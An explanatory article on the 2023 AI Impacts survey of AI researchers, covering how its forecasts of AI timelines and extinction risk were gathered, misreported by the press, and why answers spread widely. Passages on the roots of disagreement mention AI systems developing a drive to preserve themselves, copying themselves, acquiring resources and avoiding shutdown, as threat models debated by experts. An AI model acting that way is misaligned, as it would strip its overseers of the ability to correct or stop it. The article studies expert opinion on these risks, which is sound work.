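# Do AI researchers "deeply disagree"? The spread of answers in the 2023 expert survey

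## What was the 2023 survey, and how did it come to stand for deep disagreement?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a recurring poll of people who publish research on artificial intelligence. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, led each time by its co-founder, Katja Grace. Respondents forecast when machines will manage particular tasks, when they will outdo people at everything, and how well or badly that will turn out for humanity. The 2023 round, with 2,778 respondents, was to its authors' knowledge the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) presented the results in a preprint in January 2024, before peer review. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version under the same title in the *Journal of Artificial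 Intelligence Research* in October 2025. That version also covers the 2022 round.

Reporters drew two different stories from the preprint. The far more common one was that AI researchers put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 5%. The other was that they have no common view of where their field is heading. Both stories have a basis in the results, but reporters got parts of each wrong, often by confusing how likely respondents think something is with how many respondents think it.

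### The sample

Grace and her colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 researchers who had published in 2022 at any of six venues. Five are conferences. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR focus on machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, while AAAI and IJCAI cover all of AI. The sixth is the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR). The 2022 round of the survey covered only NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 people answered it.

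The team found email addresses for 20,066 of these authors, of which 1,607 failed. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. Respondents could claim $50, which AI Impacts offered to everyone after a pilot in which the paid group replied at a substantially higher rate than the unpaid group. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's method. It was deliberately vague, because mentioning extinction might have attracted people worried about it and put off everyone else. A paper at one of these venues is good evidence that its author does AI research but not that they are skilled at forecasting, and Grace and colleagues warned that they knew of no such skill among their respondents.

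Nobody answered the whole questionnaire. To fit in more questions without tiring people, AI Impacts showed most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, so some results rest on far fewer than 2,778 people. About 250 people, for example, estimated the date for each of 39 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. AI Impacts later pointed out that, on average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, so the smaller counts don't mean that respondents skipped the awkward questions, as some readers thought. Because the groups were chosen at random, each is a fair sample of the 2,778, though not necessarily of the whole field.

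### The questions

Two of the questions about timing sound nearly alike. One asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other asked about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, respondents had to ignore work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether employers would adopt them. For HLMI, they also had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The HLMI question was answered by 1,714 people and the FAOL question by 774.

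For HLMI, half of the respondents named the number of years until its chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave its chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way each person supplied three points, and Grace and her colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to them. Write F₁(t) for the probability that the first respondent gives to HLMI by year t, F₂(t) for the second, and so on up to the last of n respondents. The aggregate forecast is the plain average of these curves:

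F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The much-quoted year 2047 is where this averaged curve passes 50%. The same procedure gives 2116 for FAOL. Averaging produces a single curve however far apart the individual curves are, so neither year represents agreement among researchers.

Nearly all respondents (2,704 people) answered one question about the consequences of HLMI. They had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and judge how positive or negative they expected "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run". They divided 100% among five outcomes: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad and extremely bad. The example given for the best outcome was rapid growth in human flourishing, and the example for the worst was human extinction.

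Almost all respondents also received one of three questions more directly about extinction. All three were about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so a respondent who had in mind a future where people survive without any power could also give a high number. The questions differed in the cause they named and whether they set a time limit. The medians and means below come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organisation's summary of the survey.

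| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances | Next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest, and the mean is their average. Suppose five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 64%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16%, because the one high answer pulls up the mean but not the median. Something similar happened in the survey, where the means are roughly two to three times the medians. Neither number measures the spread, or how far apart the answers are. For example, a median of 5% could come from a thousand people who all answered 5%. A common measure of spread is the range that holds the middle half of the answers.

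### Where the talk of disagreement came from

Grace and colleagues raised the idea that AI researchers disagree before presenting their results in the preprint. In the introduction, they described "a lack of apparent consensus" among experts as part of the background to the survey, citing earlier work by two of them. In the abstract, they reported disagreement over whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity. They wrote at the start of the discussion that participants had expressed "a wide range of views on almost every question".

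In the same sentence, Grace and colleagues went on to say that some of the biggest areas of consensus were on "how wide-open possibilities for ...", and they called this uncertainty striking. Uncertainty is different from a wide range of views, because one person can be uncertain without differing from anyone else. The passage moves from the range of views to the uncertainty without a break, and a reader in a hurry could easily take both as evidence of quarrelling. In the journal version, Grace and colleagues kept the sentence but dropped the remark about missing consensus from the introduction and the one about faster or slower progress from the abstract.

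Grace was blunter in a post for the AI Impacts blog that January, writing that "individuals disagreed a lot" about the dates for HLMI and FAOL. The remark appeared next to a graph that showed individual forecasts as thin lines. On the risks, she wrote that there were "few confident optimists or pessimists", since most people who hoped for a very good outcome also gave some probability to a very bad one. So the plainest statement of disagreement by anyone on the team was about timelines, and it does not describe two camps divided over the risks.

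Press coverage changed what the researchers were said to disagree about. On 4 January 2024, Semafor's *Researchers think there’s a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reported that nearly 58% of the researchers thought AI could have catastrophic consequences, but that they "disagreed widely about the nature of the risks". This loosely paraphrases the preprint, where the closest remark is that views ranged widely on the social consequences of advanced AI, including good ones.

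A day later, The Decoder published the clearest statement of the no-consensus story, *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is*. It opened with the claim that the scientific community has no consensus on AI's risks and opportunities. Its first example was the question about the pace of progress, on which respondents did split between slower, faster and the present speed. The writer seems to have worked partly from Grace's post. Grace wrote that "high hopes and dire concerns are usually found together", and The Decoder's article has "High hopes and gloomy fears often lie close together". "Deeply disagree" is a fair paraphrase of coverage like this, though "fragmented" is about as close as the headlines came to saying it.

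The Decoder's article also contains a mistake that makes the field look more divided than the survey found it. The article says that 52% of respondents expect positive effects from AI, 27% expect more negative ones, and 9% expect extremely negative ones. These figures are actually the mean probabilities that respondents gave to different long-run outcomes. On average, they gave 23% to an extremely good outcome and 29% to one good on balance, which makes 52%, and they gave 18% and 9% to the two bad outcomes, which makes 27%. If every respondent had given the worst outcome a 9% chance, the mean would still be 9%, but nobody would be expecting catastrophe. By reading probabilities as shares of respondents, the writer presented individual researchers' uncertainty as disagreement between groups of researchers. The preprint does give one actual share of respondents, the 68.3% who found good outcomes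 more likely than bad ones. The Decoder printed that figure too, but didn't mention that it is hard to reconcile with the 52%.

### The 5% headlines

Headlines rarely described a fragmented field. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which is mainly about researchers' objections to the survey, opens by describing the early January headlines as variations on a single theme, the 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. New Scientist's headline was "There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct, say scientists", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Inamori International Center for Ethics and Excellence's Émile Torres weighs in* (2024), a notice about a researcher who had commented on the results. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* is much the same. VentureBeat's headline focused on timelines, giving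 a 50% chance that AI beats humans at all tasks in 20 years. Even Semafor, which covered the disagreement in its text, put the 5% in its headline.

A headline of this kind makes the answers of 2,778 people look like a single shared forecast. The 5% is a median, so about half of the respondents gave that much or more, and a good many gave at least 10%. Two headlines preserved some of this spread by making the number a lower bound: FOX 9's *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* (2024) and the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024). This fits the finding that 57.8% of respondents gave 5% or more to an extremely bad outcome. The body of the FOX 9 article dropped the lower bound, reporting that almost 58% of respondents said there is "a 5% chance".

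Other reports confused the median with the mean. In the IFLScience article *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, Felton (2024) wrote that the "mean prediction" for extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, and that it was the same for the version of the question with a 100-year limit. Those figures are the medians, and the means were 16.2% and 14.4%. IT Brew (2024) made a similar mistake with "an average estimate of 5%". The error matters because it hides some of the spread in the answers. A minority of respondents gave very high answers, which raised the means well above the medians, and a reader who takes 5% for the mean has no reason to suspect that this minority exists.

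The Independent's *Chance that AI could cause humans to go extinct, scientists say* reported that 48% of participants saw a 5% chance of extinction or another extremely bad outcome. In fact, 48% was the share of net optimists, those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, who gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance. Among all respondents the share was 57.8%, so in this case the error made the researchers look less worried than they were.

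Eight months later the survey also served as evidence of unanimity. In September 2024 Tharin Pillay's TIME profile, *Katja Grace*, told a general audience that the views of AI researchers vary widely but "they all agree" that AI safety research needs priority. The profile also said that the date for a 10% chance of HLMI had moved a decade closer since the previous survey, when it had moved two years, from 2029 to 2027. On safety research the respondents did lean heavily one way, which Grace and colleagues called "broad agreement", but they were not unanimous. Of the 1,329 people who answered that question, 70% wanted society to give such research more priority than it had (36% wanted more and 34% much more), 22% thought the present level about right, and 8% wanted less.

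## How far apart were the answers, and where did researchers agree?

### Timelines

The aggregate dates are 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, but individual answers lie decades apart for HLMI and centuries apart for FAOL. The spread is easiest to see in the numbers respondents entered, before any curves were fitted. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis published by AI Impacts, lists these numbers by percentile. About 70% of the answers to each question lie between the values in the outer two columns below.

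| Question | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Chance of HLMI within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance of HLMI within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| Years until a 50% chance of FAOL | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| Chance of FAOL within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% |
| Chance of FAOL within 50 years | 0% | 10% | 60% |

Counted from 2023, the first row spans 2030 to 2073 and the fourth spans 2043 to 2223. Means would be useless for the rows measured in years. Grace and colleagues entered "never" as 100 million years, so the mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL is about 784,000 years. Fewer than one "never" in a hundred answers is enough to produce a mean that large.

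Adamczewski also calculated a single measure of spread. He drew a curve through each respondent's three points and found, for each year, the range of probabilities given by the middle half of respondents. He pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, on the grounds that the two questions describe nearly the same event. For 2048, the middle half gave full automation a chance of between 1% and 60%. For 2103, the range was 25% to 100%.

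Pooling makes these ranges wider than they would be for either question alone, since respondents gave much later dates for occupations than for tasks. This difference between the questions explains some of the gap between 1% and 60%, but not all of it. In the table, the chance of HLMI within 20 years runs from 4% to 75% without any FAOL answers. Answers about a single occupation could also vary widely. When respondents estimated the chance that machines could fully take over the job of a retail salesperson by 2043, the middle half of the answers ran from 30% to 90%.

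The graph in the survey paper can leave the opposite impression. It shows the aggregate forecast with a shaded band around it, and the band is narrower for 2023 than for 2022, as if researchers had moved closer together. The band is a 95% confidence interval for the average curve, so it shows how precisely the survey pins down the average and not how far individuals lie from it. The uncertainty in an average shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of people:

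standard error ≈ s / √n

Here, s is the spread of the individual answers and n is the number of respondents. The HLMI question had 461 usable answers in 2022 and 1,714 in 2023. If the spread had been the same in both years, the larger sample alone would have made the 2023 band about half as wide. Grace and colleagues warn in the caption that the thinner band does not come from "respondents' predictions converging". Adamczewski shows that a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire graph.

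The answers to the two questions were also distributed differently. Adamczewski plotted how many respondents gave each probability for a given year. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, he found one big cluster near 0% and another near 100%, and called opinion "extremely polarised". For HLMI, he found a wide, lopsided range but no such division in any year. The FAOL result for late this century comes closest to showing two camps, but FAOL was the less prominent forecast. Of seven papers Adamczewski checked that cite the survey's HLMI or FAOL dates, six gave only the HLMI date.

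His own headline forecast is a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 2073 date differs from 2047 and 2116 because he pooled the questions and took the median respondent at each year instead of the mean. He had "very low" confidence that the median is the better choice, so 2073 is no more authoritative than the other two dates. He was much more confident that any summary should show the range of responses.

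Respondents did not seem to think their views were far from their colleagues'. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10% said "a lot", while 46% said "a moderate amount" and 44% "not much". This is compatible with widely spread forecasts, because someone who gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within seven years and someone who gives it the same chance within 50 are both closer to the median of 20 years than to each other.

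### The chance of a very bad outcome

Respondents' median probability for an extremely bad long-run outcome of HLMI was 5%, and the mean was 9%. Some 42% of respondents put the probability below 5%, while 38% put it at 10% or more.

The three questions about extinction or severe disempowerment drew somewhat higher answers, with medians of 5% or 10%. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% was 47% when the question named future AI advances, 51% when it named human inability to control AI, and 41% when it set a limit of 100 years. (In one passage Grace and colleagues describe these as the shares above 10%. That can't be right for the second question, because if 51% had answered above 10%, the median would be above 10% too.)

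The question about future AI advances has the widest gap between median and mean, 5% against 16.2%, so some of the answers must have been high. Half of the respondents gave 5% or less, which adds at most 2.5 points to the mean. About another 3% gave between 5% and 10%, which adds at most 0.3 points. The answers of the remaining 47% must average at least 28% to make up the other 13.4 points. Many of these respondents therefore thought that extinction or something like it was a serious possibility, while half of all respondents put the chance at 5% or less.

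The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome of HLMI was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But between the last two rounds, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Researchers did not divide neatly by seniority. Among respondents whose work had more than 10,000 citations, 56% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, close to the figure for all respondents. The share was lower, at 48%, among those with 20 or more years in their field.

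### Pace, safety research and nearer harms

Respondents also split over how fast AI should advance, which was The Decoder's first example of a fragmented field. Grace and colleagues asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. 5% chose much slower, 30% somewhat slower, 27% the current speed, 23% somewhat faster and 16% much faster. In total, 35% preferred slower progress and 39% preferred faster, so neither of these nor the current speed had a majority. But 80% chose either the current speed or one step away from it, so most of the disagreement was over a modest change. And because the question was about optimism, people who chose "somewhat slower" don't necessarily support a law or treaty to slow AI down.

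Respondents agreed much more about safety research. In 2023, 70% wanted society to give it higher priority, up from 49% in 2016, and they outnumbered those who wanted it to have lower priority by almost nine to one. But the category was broad, so two people could both answer "more" while wanting to fund quite different work. Grace and colleagues defined it as research aimed primarily at minimising the risks of AI, and their examples included making algorithms easier to interpret, policy research and work on long-term existential risks. Half of the respondents also saw an example about bias in AI models, which made no difference to the result.

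Grace and colleagues summarised the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that with highly advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and asked respondents about this problem. In 2023, 54% called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than those other problems. A majority (55%) also said that people's concerns about future AI risks come to a large extent or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

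The strongest agreement in the survey was about misinformation. Of the 1,345 people who judged eleven worrying scenarios for the next thirty years, 86% thought that the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Large majorities felt the same about AI systems manipulating public opinion (79%), dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%), authoritarian rulers using it to control their populations (73%) and AI worsening economic inequality (71%). Opinion was more evenly divided about near-full automation leaving most people economically powerless, with 47% expressing that level of concern. These percentages measure concern rather than probability. A respondent might call a scenario concerning because it is likely or because it would be disastrous, and Grace and colleagues could not tell which.

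Researchers agreed less about what AI systems themselves will be like. The survey asked about eleven traits that some advanced systems might have by 2043, and for each trait, at most 55% of respondents answered "very likely" or "very unlikely." Opinion leaned more clearly one way on whether users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for the systems' choices. This seemed unlikely or very unlikely to 61% of respondents, and likely or very likely to 20%.

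### Later surveys

The October 2025 journal paper includes no results from the 2024 round of ESPAI. Other surveys since 2023 asked different people different questions, so a change in the numbers doesn't necessarily mean that researchers changed their minds.

The largest is *What are AI researchers worried about?* by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL), which analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. The team invited a random selection of almost 100,000 authors of AI preprints, including people who apply AI in other sciences or study it as social scientists, and offered no payment. The response rate was 7.6%, about half that of the 2023 survey.

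O'Donovan and colleagues asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for probabilities, and sorted the written answers into categories. No worry dominated, with malicious use first at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came to 3.4%. Adding the related categories of alignment and control, disempowerment, and advanced AI would bring the total to 10.4% at most, or less if some answers fell into more than one category.

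The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's article *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers that the team's survey "suggests not". That conclusion is stronger than the survey question supports. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance may still worry most about deepfakes, which already exist, and would then count among the 97% who named something else. The 2023 results make this plausible, since 86% of those asked were seriously concerned about false information and between 41% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or severe disempowerment. The UCL figure does show that few researchers put existential risk first when nobody has suggested it to them.

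O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the 2023 survey for treating researchers as forecasters, which they think sheds "very little light on diversity or uncertainty" in the field. They are right that it treats researchers as forecasters, but the individual forecasts, plotted together, show a good deal of diversity. Grace and colleagues also asked about ten harms besides misinformation. The long list of top worries from the UCL question is weak evidence of disagreement, because a person who names privacy and a person who names jobs may agree completely about both.

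The two surveys had similar results on the overall balance of good and bad. In the UCL survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or equal its risks, and 9% thought the risks greater. In the 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes of HLMI more likely than bad ones. Researchers were more divided over artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people in all areas. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. O'Donovan and colleagues did not define the term, so some of that division may be about what AGI means. They also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The two results are compatible, since a person can believe that AGI is inevitable but will require new methods.

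Two smaller surveys from 2026 sampled people already interested in the danger. One covered 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety, whose views tell us about that community but not about the field as a whole. The other, Kestin and Soares's *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), shows how much the answers depend on who is asked. Kestin and Soares asked a version of the first extinction question at a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Even before the talk, the median answer of the 89 audience members they tracked was between 40% and 60%, against 5% for the researchers in 2023. Kestin and Soares had told the audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised the answers.

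Opinion may have shifted most on the pace of progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. In 2023, 35% preferred slower progress. The comparison is loose because the 2023 question covered AI progress in general and did not offer stopping as an answer.

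Some employees of AI companies also support being able to slow down. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked for the option to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. The number of signatures doesn't show how many of their colleagues disagree.

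## Why did the answers spread so widely?

Two researchers may give different numbers because they hold different beliefs, because they understood the question differently, or because they had no settled number in mind until they were asked. The 2023 survey shows signs of all three. Much of the uncertainty in its results also came from individual respondents who were unsure themselves and spread their probabilities over very different futures.

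### Uncertainty within each person

Grace and colleagues report that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both an extremely good and an extremely bad long-run outcome from HLMI. Even 1% for each would count, but many respondents gave more than that. 48% of net optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 59% of net pessimists gave an extremely good one at least that much.

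An average forecast doesn't show whether each person is unsure or whether people disagree with each other. Suppose ten people estimate the chance that HLMI will exist by a certain year. If all ten say 50%, they agree completely, but each is very unsure. If five say 10% and five say 90%, the average is still 50%, but each person is fairly confident and the two groups disagree sharply.

Variance separates the two cases. For an event that either happens or doesn't, a forecast of p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0 when someone is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at 50%. If pᵢ is one person's forecast and p̄ is the average of all the forecasts, then:

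p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The left side is the total variance of the average forecast. The first term on the right measures personal uncertainty, and the second measures differences between people.

| | Ten people say 50% | Five say 10%, five say 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 50% | 50% |
| Variance from personal uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Variance from differences between people | 0 | 0.16 |
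| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The real answers fall between these extremes, and we can roughly estimate where from Adamczewski's percentiles. For the chance of HLMI within 20 years, his 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles are 4%, 30% and 75%. If a third of respondents gave each of these answers, the total variance would be 0.23, and differences between people would account for 0.09 of it, a little over a third. For HLMI within 40 years, they would account for 0.12 out of 0.25, just under half. So respondents differed a lot, but more than half of the uncertainty in the average forecast came from their own doubt.

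### The wording of the questions

Some differences between answers come from the question's format rather than from respondents' beliefs. The aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years when respondents had to name years, but within 34 years when they had to give probabilities for set years. Grace and colleagues assigned the formats at random, so the gap must come almost entirely from the format. Fixing the years also produced later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

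The question format still explains only a small part of the spread. Among people who all answered in years, the middle 70% of answers for a 50% chance of HLMI ranged from 7 to 50 years, a factor of about seven. Answers differed between the formats by a factor of two.

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is larger, at about 70 years, and harder to understand, because machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the gap exists, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to forecast the automation of four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then think of one that would be among the last to be automated.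 That may have brought the hardest cases to mind.

Respondents also answered a less direct question about how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Extending that rate of progress gave a median of 19 years until human-level performance, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL.

Some respondents also struggled with the format. In the timing questions, 206 of 2,752 people gave at least one answer in which a milestone was less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. Grace and colleagues removed those answers. They also removed 117 other answers whose probabilities added up to 100%, from 67 people who had made this mistake elsewhere, because these people still seemed to be misreading the question.

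The median probability was 5% for extinction from AI advances in general but 10% for extinction from human inability to control AI, even though the second is only one form of the first and so can't be more probable. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. The share giving at least 10% was only four percentage points higher for the narrower question, but that was enough to move the median from one popular round number to the next.

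A far larger effect appeared among members of the public. In a 2023 report on a tournament for forecasting threats to humanity, Ezra Karger and colleagues also described a survey of college graduates. When asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median chance of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, they first read examples of other probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The median became 1 in 30 million. The first answer is about 600,000 times the second. If AI researchers are as easy to sway, their 5% might mean little more than "unlikely".

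Katja Grace replies to this in the AI Impacts FAQ. She argues that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001%, but feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if those answers were also clumsy attempts to express tiny probabilities. She knew of only one study that had found the effect, and nobody had shown that the "1 in X" answers were more reliable. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and had probably come across other low-probability events in doing so, also gave numbers that were similar to everyone else's or somewhat higher.

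Her first point is a good argument against rounding but a weaker one against suggestion. A person with no number in mind has nothing to round and may pick something that looks small on the scale provided, which could easily be 5% on a percentage scale. The examples in the follow-up may equally have pulled the graduates' answers down, so their answer of 1 in 30 million is no better a guide to what they believed. In the survey paper, Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to their respondents, though they expect technical training to weaken it.

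Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it encouraged speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen, and that it was vague about what the AI could do and when. This vagueness probably widened the spread. If one respondent pictures an engineered virus and another pictures people gradually losing control of the economy, they are in effect answering different questions. Grace acknowledges in the AI Impacts FAQ that it is unclear how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction and how much for severe disempowerment. But a question about a single mechanism would not have measured how much risk respondents saw overall.

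Even careful people can answer similar-sounding questions with very different numbers. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this with a die. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) You know that one side has a star, and three other sides might have one. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, 1/6 is a reasonable answer, because you know of only one star. If they ask whether a star could come up, 4/6 is also reasonable. Estimates of extinction risk may differ for a similar reason. A researcher who counts only the dangers supported by good evidence will give a low number, and one who counts every danger that nobody has ruled out will give a high one, even if they agree about the evidence.

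### Different beliefs

Some of the spread does reflect different beliefs. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, for example, respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. But a list of probabilities doesn't show why people hold their views, and two smaller studies tried to find out.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked at what researchers know about AI safety. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Respondents rated their familiarity with eight technical terms, four of them from AI safety, and their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

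Respondents' beliefs formed two clusters. In one, people saw AI as a tool that humans can control, thought the risks were overstated and believed that we could always turn off a badly behaved system. In the other, people saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. People in the first cluster tended to know less about AI safety. Some 63% of all respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Those more familiar with the term tended to agree less that the risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Of those who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

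Field's data are too weak to establish his suggestion that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. A correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The cause could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme where Field did the study. They knew the terms and were much more worried than everyone else, so they may account for part of the correlation.

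Field also gave each participant one of four short texts at random. Three were warnings about AI or other technology, and one was an ordinary news article. Opinions barely changed after the reading. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that unfamiliarity is the main obstacle. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey after the reading, and Field warns that people already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to take part.

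Much longer exposure to the arguments didn't produce agreement either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the tournament mentioned above, in which specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with a strong forecasting record) debated threats to humanity for four months. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and neither group changed the other's views much.

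The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, followed it with a smaller project in April and May 2023 to find out why. It recruited eleven people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven who were concerned about it. For eight weeks they read background material, argued online and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

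Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with that fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and the public were paying more attention to AI risk.

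Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues weighed four explanations for the gap in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They found moderate evidence against lack of effort or understanding as a cause, because participants on each side could summarise the other side's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the gap. One of the best test questions was whether evaluators would find, by 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to only 21.5.

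Expectations about the longer term mattered more. Both groups thought that AI would very probably outperform people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100 (medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). But the concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. When the forecasts covered the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, the two groups were close, at 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics, so much of their disagreement was about when things would happen.

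The fourth explanation is that people reason differently about the future. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. Concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others. The groups also disagreed about whether extinction or survival needs explaining. Suppose the outcome depends on five independent steps, each with an even chance of going well or badly. If all five must go wrong for humanity to die out, the risk is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If all five must go right for humanity to survive, the risk is about 97%. Sceptics tended to reason in the first way and concerned participants in the second.

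This project can't show how common either view is among AI researchers. The institute picked the participants because they disagreed, so the gap between 0.12% and 20% was by design, and most of the sceptics were not AI specialists. With 22 people, a few individuals could shift the results. Forecasts also varied within each group. At the end, the sceptics' forecasts ranged from 0.0001% to 2% and the concerned group's from 2.4% to 55%. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the participants held many sets of views about AI risk rather than two.

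### Who answered, and who didn't

The spread would also be misleading if the people who answered the 2023 survey were not representative of AI researchers. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation, as she generally does when strangers email her asking her to do more work. She told Scientific American that such surveys probably attract people who get less email or are keen to be heard, and so draw more junior people. She also objected that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

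Such a bias could have been large, since 85% of the researchers with working addresses did not take part. Grace tested for it by looking at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and so were unlikely to have answered out of concern about it. According to the AI Impacts FAQ, their median for extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents, so AI safety enthusiasts were not responsible for that figure.

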